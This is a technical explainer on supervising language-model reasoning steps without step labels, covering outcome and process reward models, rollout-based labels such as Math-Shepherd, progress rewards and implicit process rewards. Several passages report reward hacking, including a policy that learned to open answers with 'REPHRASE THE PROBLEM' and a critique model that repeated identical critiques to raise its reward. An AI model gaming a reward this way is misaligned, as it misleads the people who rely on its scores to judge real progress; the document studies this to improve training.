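# Supervising intermediate reasoning steps without step-level correctness labels

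## What it means to supervise reasoning steps, and why step labels are scarce

A language model usually works through a hard problem by writing intermediate lines, each building on the problem and the text so far, before stating a result. In training, outcome supervision rewards only the result, while process supervision rewards the lines that lead to it. The unit of process supervision is the step, which is a piece of the solution, such as a line or a paragraph, that a reader can judge given what precedes it. Researchers call the model being trained to write these solutions the policy.

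A model asked "What is 16/64 of 200?" might first cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, then take 1/4 of 200 to get 50. The answer is right because 16/64 happens to equal 1/4, but canceling a digit that appears in both the numerator and denominator is not a valid rule of arithmetic. On "What is 16/65 of 130?", the same method turns 16/65 into 1/5 and gives 26, when the correct answer is 32.

An answer label records only whether the final answer is correct, usually based on a comparison with a reference answer. A step label records whether a person or a machine judged a single step to be correct. The answer label for this solution is "correct", but a careful reader would label its first step incorrect.

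### Rewarding the answer

Most outcome supervision now takes the form of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy samples several solutions to a question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which set off wide interest in this method, describes a model trained with 16 sampled solutions per question. The only reward on its reasoning was for keeping to a set format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

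The size of each update depends on the group-relative advantage, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of G solutions with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes every token of the solution more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the 16/64 question and two reach the correct answer, 50. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct attempts get +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. If one of the correct attempts cancelled the sixes, that invalid step gets the same +1 as a valid step in the other. An attempt that reduced the fraction properly but then multiplied wrongly gets −1 on every step, including the correct reduction. The textbook *Foundations of Large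 Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) treats this as a case of the credit assignment problem, because the reward applies to the whole solution and doesn't show which step was responsible for it.

### The labelled approach

The obvious remedy is to have people read the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of supervising steps and supervising only final answers, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They measured the share of wrong final answers and also the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step, which they called trace error. A model trained only on final answers and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got nearly the same share of problems wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But trace error was 19.8%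 for the answer-trained model and 11.4% for the imitation-trained one. In one problem about counting face masks used over two days, the answer-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer of 12.

They also trained two kinds of reward model, which score solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution and can be trained on answer labels alone. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and they trained theirs on 9,856 human step labels from 1,560 solutions. When they sampled 96 solutions per problem from the imitation-trained model and used the PRM to choose among them, trace error fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. With the ORM it fell to 4.4%, and the difference between the two results is well within the noise of the ratings.

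So a model trained without step labels did almost as well at avoiding bad steps. Its step-by-step predictions even agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the ORM than working out the answer itself. They also warned against generalising, because in simple arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. Much of the later work that avoids step labels depends on how well this result holds for harder problems.

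*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied the labelled approach at its largest scale. The OpenAI team sampled solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, from a model built on GPT-4, and paid people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral up to the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In smaller simulations, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

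The PRM then chose among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat both an ORM and a majority vote, by a margin that grew with the number of samples. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the vote 61.3%. The two reward models' training sets differed too much for a controlled comparison, so the team repeated it at small scale, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Process supervision again did better, at every data size. All these scores measure only final answers, so they show that step labels help to find right answers, but not whether the chosen solutions are sound. The team also did no reinforcement learning, so no policy was under pressure to exploit the PRM.

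### Three things a good step can be

Both projects told annotators to combine several properties into one label. DeepMind's annotators looked for the first "major mistake", which meant either a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. OpenAI's labellers gave a positive mark only to a step that was correct, was easy to verify and made progress. A correct step that made no progress got a neutral mark, and a step whose computations were hard to verify got a negative one.

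A reasoning step can be valid, valuable or convincing without being all three. It is valid if it follows from what precedes it. Its value is the chance that a given model reaches the right final answer when it continues from that step. It is convincing if the judge, the model or person whose verdict sets the reward, is likely to accept it. Suppose a model computes 16/64 × 200 and cancels the sixes to get 1/4. This step is invalid, but its value is close to 1, since almost any model that has reached 1/4 will go on to 50. A judge who only confirms that 16/64 equals 1/4 will accept the step, while one who asks for the reason will not. If the model instead multiplies first and writes 3,200/64, the step is valid whichever model writes it, but its value is low for a model that is bad at long division and high for one that is good at it.

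The literature does not consistently use separate terms for validity and value. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticize PRMs for measuring only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. This criticism is fair for PRMs trained on estimates of value, but less so for one trained on PRM800K. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the same name for both kinds of model, and reserves it for models of step correctness.

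It is harder to judge whether a step is valid after a solution has gone wrong. If a step computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra in later lines can be flawless but use the wrong value, and readers will disagree about whether those lines are correct. Most datasets therefore record only where the first error occurs. Even the first error can be hard to locate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a mistake may look plausible where it occurs and become apparent only through its consequences, so a checker who reads forward blames a later line.

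### Using step scores, and gaming them

The simplest use of step scores is Best-of-N, which samples N solutions and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. Using the lowest probability instead changed their result by less than a point.

Guided search applies the scores while the solution is incomplete. The policy proposes several versions of the next step, the PRM picks one, and the policy continues from it. Uesato and colleagues did this with 96 candidates per step to produce solutions for further training. In their early trials, guided search did slightly worse on test questions than ranking finished solutions.

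In reinforcement learning, the step scores change the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* adapts the group-relative advantage to step scores. It standardises each score against all the step scores in the group, then credits each token with the sum of the standardised scores from its own step through the last. A bad step lowers the credit of its own tokens and those in earlier steps, but not those in later steps.

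The harder a score is optimised, the more its flaws matter. Reward hacking occurs when measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. A similar but milder problem can appear even in Best-of-N, where the policy never changes. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's ORM fell slightly as the number of samples grew, because larger pools contained more wrong solutions that it wrongly scored highly. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same samples.

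Reinforcement learning can exploit such flaws in a reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a process reward for resembling critiques written by people. When resemblance was measured by recall, the share of the human points that the model covered, the model learned to produce too many critiques. A measure that also penalised surplus points worked until late in training, when the model began repeating identical critiques and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The fix was to instruct the model comparing the critiques to check for repetition first, which addresses this exploit but gives little assurance against others.

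DeepSeek kept both outcome and process neural reward models out of its reasoning training, citing the risk of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the course of that project, lists two further reasons the company gave for dropping process reward models (PRMs): a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning, and its correctness is hard to judge. The company also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". One company's attempts, abandoned in the early stages of a project, are weak evidence that reward hacking is inevitable, but the worry is well founded.

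### Measuring whether a checker finds the error

Best-of-N scores depend on the policy as much as on the reward model, and they don't test whether the reward model identified the wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), built at Alibaba, tests this directly. Twelve open models wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level, and human experts marked the first error in each flawed solution. The checker has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of its accuracy on flawed solutions, a, and its accuracy on sound ones, b. A checker that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 100%, so it scores zero. One with accuracies of 90% and 50% scores 64, below the plain average of 70.

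The annotations also show how often a solution with a correct final answer contains a bad step. The experts found errors in 3.5% of such solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the exact rates are dated, but the error rate rose with difficulty for every model in the study. This weakens the case for using answer labels in place of step labels on hard problems.

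Among the checkers, the published open PRMs averaged between 26.6 and 42.1. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K reached 56.5, so human labels helped considerably. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which was only prompted to find the first error, scored 87.9.

### Why the labels run out

Authors usually attribute the scarcity of step labels to cost. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for PRMs, paid annotators 2 US dollars per question, each of which took about ten minutes. At that rate, labeling 75,000 solutions, the size of PRM800K, would take 12,500 hours and cost 150,000 dollars, which a large company can afford. Harder material takes much longer to label. Pandit and colleagues spent more than 500 hours of expert work, including three rounds of review, on 200 solutions by frontier models to olympiad-style problems. At two and a half hours each, 75,000 such solutions would take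 over ninety years of full-time work.

Qualified annotators are the scarcer resource. Even for grade-school problems, only 21 of DeepMind's 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test. OpenAI admitted labellers who agreed with its reference labels at least 75% of the time, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers that up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. That is a worst case, because OpenAI kept testing its labellers and removed those whose work got worse.

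ProcessBench used experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who were hesitant until they had reference solutions. It discarded about 30% of the solutions being labeled because no three of the five annotators agreed. Disagreement is worst on solutions that reach the right answer, where step labels would be most useful. When DeepMind's raters judged whether such solutions were sound throughout, they agreed 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.34.

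Step labels also become less useful as models change. PRM800K's labels all come from solutions by one GPT-4-based model, and a policy's solutions drift during training from those its reward model learned from. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy, and describes retraining it on fresh samples during training. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading open PRM, has an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, whose solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of that drop comes from harder problems and stricter marking rather than new kinds of error. But the weaker checkers marked nearly every step correct, which suggests that they did not recognize the errors in these solutions.

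Some problems may be so hard that nobody can reliably label the steps. ProcessBench acknowledges that some of the solutions it discarded may have been too difficult for its annotators, even though they had the answers. A new proof has no reference solution, and often no short final answer that a program could check.

### What can take the place of step labels

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, calls obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for process reward models. Substitutes for these labels differ in the outside supervision they need. Some need answer labels, so they only work on problems with checkable answers. Math-Shepherd, for example, scores a step by how often continuations from it (rollouts) reach the reference answer, and implicit process rewards extract step scores from a model trained on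 answer labels alone. Others need grades for whole solutions, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does for proofs. A grader must understand the entire argument but does not have to mark every line.

The most ambitious methods try to use neither step labels nor answer labels. The unsupervised process reward model (PRM) derives its training signal from a language model's own probabilities, and in debate, two models argue before a weaker judge. Repeated checking by a model and training critics on planted errors also replace human judgments of each step, although such methods may still use answer labels somewhere in training. These substitutes have not made human labels redundant. The survey reports that automatically generated step labels can be worse than human ones, and in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on machine-generated stand-in labels did very poorly on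 ProcessBench, while the best result came from a model with large-scale process supervision.

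## Labelling a step by where its continuations lead: Math-Shepherd

A game-playing program can judge a move by playing out many games from it and counting the wins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, applied this idea to written reasoning. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measured it by having a model finish the solution several times from that step. The method needs only a reference answer for each problem, not step labels.

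### From rollouts to labels

A model called the completer finishes the partial solutions. To label step i, a program cuts the solution after that step and gives the completer the problem and the first i steps. The completer samples N rollouts, and the program compares their final answers, a₁ to a_N, with the reference answer a*. It can turn the results into a hard estimate or a soft estimate:

$$
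\text{hard}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
\qquad
\text{soft}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]
$$

The hard estimate is 1 if any rollout succeeds, and the soft estimate is the fraction that succeed. Suppose a solution has four steps and the completer generates N = 8 rollouts from each. If 6, 5, 1 and 0 of them reach the reference answer, the soft estimates are 0.75, 0.625, 0.125 and 0, while the hard estimates are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The hard estimates place the first error at step 4, although the success rate fell most at step 3. The soft estimate is a direct but rough measure of a step's value for this completer. When the true value is 0.5, eight rollouts give a standard error of about 0.18.

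Rollouts are slow and need the reference answer, so the labels serve as training data for a PRM that predicts them from the text alone. Wang, Li and colleagues trained theirs on hard estimates for convenience, because a language model can learn to output one of two special tokens, meaning "has potential" and "no potential", without changing its architecture.

### The results of 2023

To build the dataset, Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of their 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models and removed duplicates. They used LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, as the completer, with N = 8. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

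Math-Shepherd then used the PRM to reward the policy at the end of every step during reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Mistral-7B, an open model already fine-tuned on mathematics, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model (ORM) in place of the PRM, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. The PRM produced larger gains on both datasets, but the ORM alone achieved more than 60% of each gain.

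The PRM was also tested on choosing among 256 solutions sampled from LLaMA2-70B for each of 500 MATH problems. It picked a correct solution 44.5% of the time, against 40.4% for the ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. It beat a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels too, but that comparison doesn't isolate label quality, since the automatic dataset was four times larger and PRM800K's solutions came from a different kind of model, based on GPT-4.

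Before reinforcement learning, choosing among Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning, the majority vote was more accurate, at 42.3% to the PRM's 41.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues suspected that the original PRM was too weak to supervise the improved policy.

### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

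With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find only the first error. The completer starts from the middle of a solution that reached a wrong answer. If any rollout succeeds, the algorithm assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. For a 16-step solution, four checks of eight rollouts each take 32 rollouts, compared with 128 for checking every step. In general, for M steps and k rollouts per check, the number of rollouts falls from O(kM) to O(k log M).

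OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It favors rollouts that failed when most others from the same point succeeded, since the policy should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step. The team used 1.5 million of OmegaPRM's labels for training.

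The team reports that Gemini Pro, a Google model, improved from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems. Most of this gain came from sampling 64 solutions and voting, which reached 67.2% without any PRM. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, while a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4.

Binary search can compound a labelling mistake. If the completer recovers from an error in the first half, the algorithm discards that half and marks a later step as wrong. Luo and colleagues tried to limit such noise by leaving out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model.

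### Rewarding the change in success rate

A step's value depends partly on the steps before it. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and another that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The second step has the higher value, even though it made success less likely. Under the hard estimate, both would probably count as good.

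Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward the change. If q_i is the success rate of rollouts from step i, and q₀ is the rate from the bare problem, the progress made by step i is

$$
p_i = q_i - q_{i-1}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = q_n - q_0
$$

Padding a solution with steps that leave the chance of success unchanged adds nothing to the sum, because the intermediate rates cancel.

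The rollouts come from a separate model, the prover. The policy's own success rates would add no new information in principle, because standard reinforcement learning already credits steps according to them. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak, because one that almost always succeeds or almost always fails will do so whichever step the policy has just taken. Setlur's team often used a best-of-K prover, which makes K attempts with the original policy and succeeds if any of them does. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For two candidate steps with q = 0.1 and q = 0.3, a prover with K = 4 has success rates of 0.34 and 0.76, so the gap between the steps roughly doubles. With K = 32, the rates are 0.97 and almost exactly 1, and the gap nearly disappears.

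In search experiments on Google's Gemma models, K = 4 worked best for most policies. In reinforcement learning, the 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and the 9B policy, although both policies soon became stronger than it. Policies trained with the progress reward and a reward for the final answer ended more than 7 points above those trained with outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to match them.

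Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's success rate itself instead of the change in that rate. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Asked for the value of x² + y² − z² + 2xy at x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4, it restated the question in capital letters, wrote that it only had to plug in the values, and answered −2 instead of −12. Restating a question does not hurt a capable prover's chance of success, so the step earned a high reward while contributing nothing. If the prover succeeds 90% of the time both before and after the restatement, the success rate gives a reward of 0.9 and the change gives 0. The policy never returned to solving the problems, although correct answers would have earned more, and the same pattern appeared in several training runs. The rollouts measured the prover's success accurately, but the policy could exploit the reward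 because it credited steps for success they had not caused.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) use changes in success rate without training a PRM. Ordinary PPO estimates the value of each partial solution with a second network, which is trained alongside the policy. They tested this network by computing accurate success rates from 256 rollouts per step and checking how often it identified the best of five possible next steps. For most of the training run, it did little better than chance. VinePPO instead estimates the success rate at each step of the solution from nine new rollouts, and credits every token in a step with the change in that rate.

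VinePPO gained by estimating success rates better, using rollouts from the policy itself. In principle, such rollouts should add nothing to outcome rewards, but that argument concerns exact success rates, not estimates. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's for a 1.1B model and twice as long for a 7B one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster on the smaller model and 1.5 times faster on the larger, with 9 and 2.8 times fewer updates. It also has no fixed reward model that could become less accurate as the policy changes, because its rollouts always come from the current policy.

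StepWiser, the method of Xiong and colleagues, uses a trained model that reasons before it scores. The judge reads the problem, the solution so far and a new chunk, then writes an analysis that ends with a verdict of positive or negative. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 when its verdict matches a label derived from 16 rollouts. The team compared three kinds of label. The absolute label is the hard estimate. The ratio label is positive if the success rate after the chunk, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold. The third adds a measure of progress to the success rate, as in *Rewarding Progress*. With a threshold of 0.8, the ratio label for step 3 of the four-step example would be negative, since 0.125/0.625 is 0.2.

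The scores below are averages on ProcessBench. A classifier gives its verdict without writing an analysis and learns from fixed examples.

| Label | 1.5B classifier | 1.5B StepWiser judge | 7B classifier | 7B StepWiser judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 27.2 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio | 24.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Success rate plus progress | 29.2 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 61.9 |

Labels based on change helped the 7B judge a great deal, but made little consistent difference elsewhere. Reasoning and reinforcement learning mattered more than the choice of label. One likely reason is that the judge is prompted to look for explicit errors, so it can use the model's existing knowledge of valid mathematics. Producing the labels still takes a lot of computation, about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors for the 7B model.

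### What a rollout label measures

A rollout label can be wrong about whether a step is valid even when the rollouts are accurate. In the 16/64 example, all eight rollouts from the step that cancels the sixes can reach 50, so both estimates are 1 and the invalid step gets the best possible label. Conversely, a valid step gets a label of 0 if the completer always fails at the work that remains, such as the long division in 3,200/64.

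With the hard estimate, more rollouts make the first kind of mistake more likely. If the completer recovers from an invalid step with probability q, the hard estimate labels the step good with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for the best-of-K prover. For q = 0.1, this is 34% with 4 rollouts, 57% with 8 and 99.9% with 64. Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Their hard estimates agreed with the human labels 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often at larger N, a drop they attributed to false positives.

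Agreement is much lower on harder material. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard estimates from seven completers of different sizes with human labels from PRM800K. The estimates matched the human labels for 61% to 67% of steps. Using a stronger completer did not reliably improve agreement. The 32B model scored 63%, below the 66% of a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics. A stronger completer fails less often after correct steps, but it also recovers from more incorrect ones.

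Whether rollouts place the first error too early or too late depends on how often the completer can solve the question. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran four completers on the solutions in ProcessBench and compared the first error identified from the rollouts with the one experts had marked. When a completer rarely solved the question from scratch, the rollouts tended to place the error before the real one. When a strong completer usually solved it, they tended to miss the real error and place it at a later step, though most of these late labels were close to the true location.

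Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how such noise affects a PRM. They trained the same 7B model separately on rollout labels, on verdicts from a 72B language model prompted to check each step, and on PRM800K. The rollout labels and the 72B model's verdicts covered the same 860,000 solutions. The last column gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks when the PRM chose the best of eight solutions.

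| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Sound OlympiadBench solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Prompted model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The one trained on rollouts did best on grade-school problems, but it rejected most sound solutions on OlympiadBench. This would be expected if the completer often fails on hard problems even when the work so far is correct.

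On Best-of-8, the order is reversed. This test counts only final answers, so it penalises a PRM for rejecting a solution that has bad steps but a right answer. The differences are small, though, and majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs.

A more direct test uses only the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, as in the 16/64 case. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the public Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, averaged over the four subsets, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. They also found that the released Math-Shepherd PRM gave its lowest score to the final step, where the answer usually appears, in more than 40% of solutions, which means it was working largely as an outcome reward model.

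### Repairing the labels

To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the prompted 72B model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the 72B model's verdicts. The filter kept 1.5 million solutions from a larger set of 3 million. The 7B PRM the team released, built with the same method, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on Best-of-8, where it beat the majority vote. The prompted model is ten times the size but scores 61.2 on ProcessBench, so the 7B PRM does more than reproduce the prompted model's verdicts.

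The team's other experiments favor the hard estimate. Before filtering, hard and soft labels gave similar results, but afterwards hard labels were clearly better. Requiring more successful rollouts before a step counts as good also made the PRM worse. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite on their own small test set, where soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly and hard labels 63.3%. The filter may explain the difference. Soft labels help when hard ones might be wrong, but once filtering has removed many of the wrong labels, soft labels mostly penalise sound steps for the completer's later mistakes.

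Xie and colleagues addressed self-correction by having a small language model read each successful rollout and check whether it explicitly revised the step in question. If the rollout did, it no longer counts in the step's favor. This raised the accuracy of the labels to between 67% and 71%, and the ProcessBench score of a PRM trained on them from 30.4 to 44.3. In further rounds of training, the PRM's own score replaced a label whenever the two differed strongly. This raised the ProcessBench score to 57.4, slightly above that of the PRM trained on PRM800K. But checking for revisions can't catch the 16/64 error, because 1/4 is the right value and no rollout has to correct the cancelling.

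SCAN uses no outside judge. Ding and colleagues kept only questions that the completer, a 1.5B model, usually solves. They treated solutions with right answers as wholly correct and ran rollouts only on those with wrong answers, which cut computation to 6% of the usual amount. Rollouts tend to place an error slightly after the step where it really occurs, so the steps just before the apparent error get soft labels instead of a 1. The method divides each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. For example, a step with a success rate of 0.6 gets a label of 0.75 if the completer solves the question 80% of the time. These changes raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

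SCAN saves computation by assuming that a solution with the right answer has no flawed steps. The team found few flawed solutions among those that reached the right answer on questions the completer usually solves. The assumption would be much riskier on olympiad problems, where flawed solutions often reach the right answer. A solution that cancels the sixes would also enter the training data labelled as entirely correct.

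### Whether training needs validity at all

Setlur and colleagues argue that a process reward should help the policy reach more right answers, rather than mainly measure whether steps are mathematically correct. A policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach those answers. On this view, a label that reflects value measures the right thing. Their results and those of VinePPO give the claim some support, since both methods improved accuracy without anyone judging whether individual steps were valid.

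But the two goals conflict less than this argument suggests. Zhang and colleagues combined rollouts with judgments of correctness to train the PRM they released. It was better at choosing right answers than their PRM trained on rollouts alone, and much better at finding errors. The training experiments also measure success by final answers, so they can't show whether the policy's steps became sounder. Progress rewards give no particular reason to expect sounder steps, because stating a correct intermediate result without deriving it raises the success rate as much as proving it would, and so earns the same reward. The missing derivation matters a great deal to someone who has to rely on the argument and not only the answer.

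## Reading step rewards out of a model trained only on answers: implicit process rewards

Rollout labels take a lot of compute because a model has to finish every partial solution several times. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to skip this sampling. They train an ORM on answer labels as usual, but define its reward so that it splits into a separate reward for each step. They call the result an implicit PRM.

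### A reward that splits into shares

The method starts with two copies of one language model. Training changes one copy, π, and leaves the other, the reference model π_ref, as it was. The reward for a solution y compares the probabilities that the two models assign to its text:

$$
r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad P(\text{answer correct}) = \sigma(r(y)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r(y)}}
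$$

The constant β sets the scale, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.05. Training with the cross-entropy loss raises r when the answer label is "correct" and lowers it otherwise. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same reward but learns from pairs, raising the reward of a right solution relative to that of a wrong one.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive token, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Each step therefore contributes its own share to r(y), and that share is the step's reward. Suppose a model works out 16/65 of 130 by cancelling the sixes. With β = 0.05 and invented log-ratios, the rewards might be:

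| Step | Log-ratio, summed over tokens | Step reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 16/65 × 130 | +4 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cancel the sixes to get 1/5 | −46 | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| Take 1/5 of 130 to get 26 | +2 | +0.1 | −2.0 |

The total of −2.0 corresponds to an estimated 12% chance that this solution has the right answer. The second step, which contains the error, has the lowest reward, even though the model was trained without step labels.

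The loss does not directly target this result. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a step's reward is σ(r) minus the answer label (1 or 0), which is the same for every step. Training on a wrong answer therefore lowers the reward for the sound first step as much as the reward for the cancelling step. Their rewards differ only because of other solutions in the training data. Writing out the product also occurs in many right solutions, which raise its reward again, while cancelling digits occurs mostly in wrong ones.

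### What the running total estimates

The running total after step t, written q_t, also works as an estimate of value. Let s be the first t steps and c a continuation that the reference model might write. Since e^{r/β} is just the ratio of the two probabilities,

$$
\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)}\!\left[e^{r(s,c)/\beta}\right]
= \sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c|s)\,\frac{\pi(s)\,\pi(c|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|s)}
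= \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\sum_c \pi(c|s)
= \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}
$$

The reference model's probabilities for c cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for all continuations add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

$$
q_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)}\!\left[e^{r(s,c)/\beta}\right]
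$$

So q_t is a kind of average of the rewards that the reference model's continuations would receive, and it can be computed without sampling them. A step's reward, q_t − q_{t−1}, is the change in this average, much like the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues.

The average is optimistic because the exponential gives far more weight to continuations with high rewards. As β grows, q_t approaches the plain mean, which corresponds to the soft estimate from rollouts. As β shrinks, it approaches the reward of the best continuation, which corresponds to the hard estimate. Yuan and colleagues argue that the hard estimate is too high and the soft one too low, so a value in between could be more accurate than either. But β = 0.05 can put q_t very close to the hard estimate. Suppose correct continuations have a reward of 0 and wrong ones have a reward of −4. If only one continuation in a hundred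 is correct, the mean is −3.96, while q_t is −0.23.

The derivation also holds for any two language models, trained or not. It relates q_t to the model's own reward r, not to real success. q_t is a good estimate of value only if r is accurate on the continuations the reference model would write, and training has covered very few of them.

### Choosing among solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained the reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The reward models also started from this model. Yuan and colleagues tested them with Best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using solutions separately generated by three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A solution's score was its lowest step reward. The table gives average accuracy over the three generators and N = 4, 16 and 64.

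| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same problems | 47.8% |
| AutoPSV, retrained on the same problems | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own log-probabilities, no further training | 45.8% |

The gain in accuracy over Math-Shepherd is small, especially for the cross-entropy version, which did worse than a majority vote unless its scores were used to weight the votes. The saving in computation is much larger. Collecting data and training took 38.8 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy version. (The paper's abstract presents this as a saving in training data, but the figure counts arithmetic operations.)

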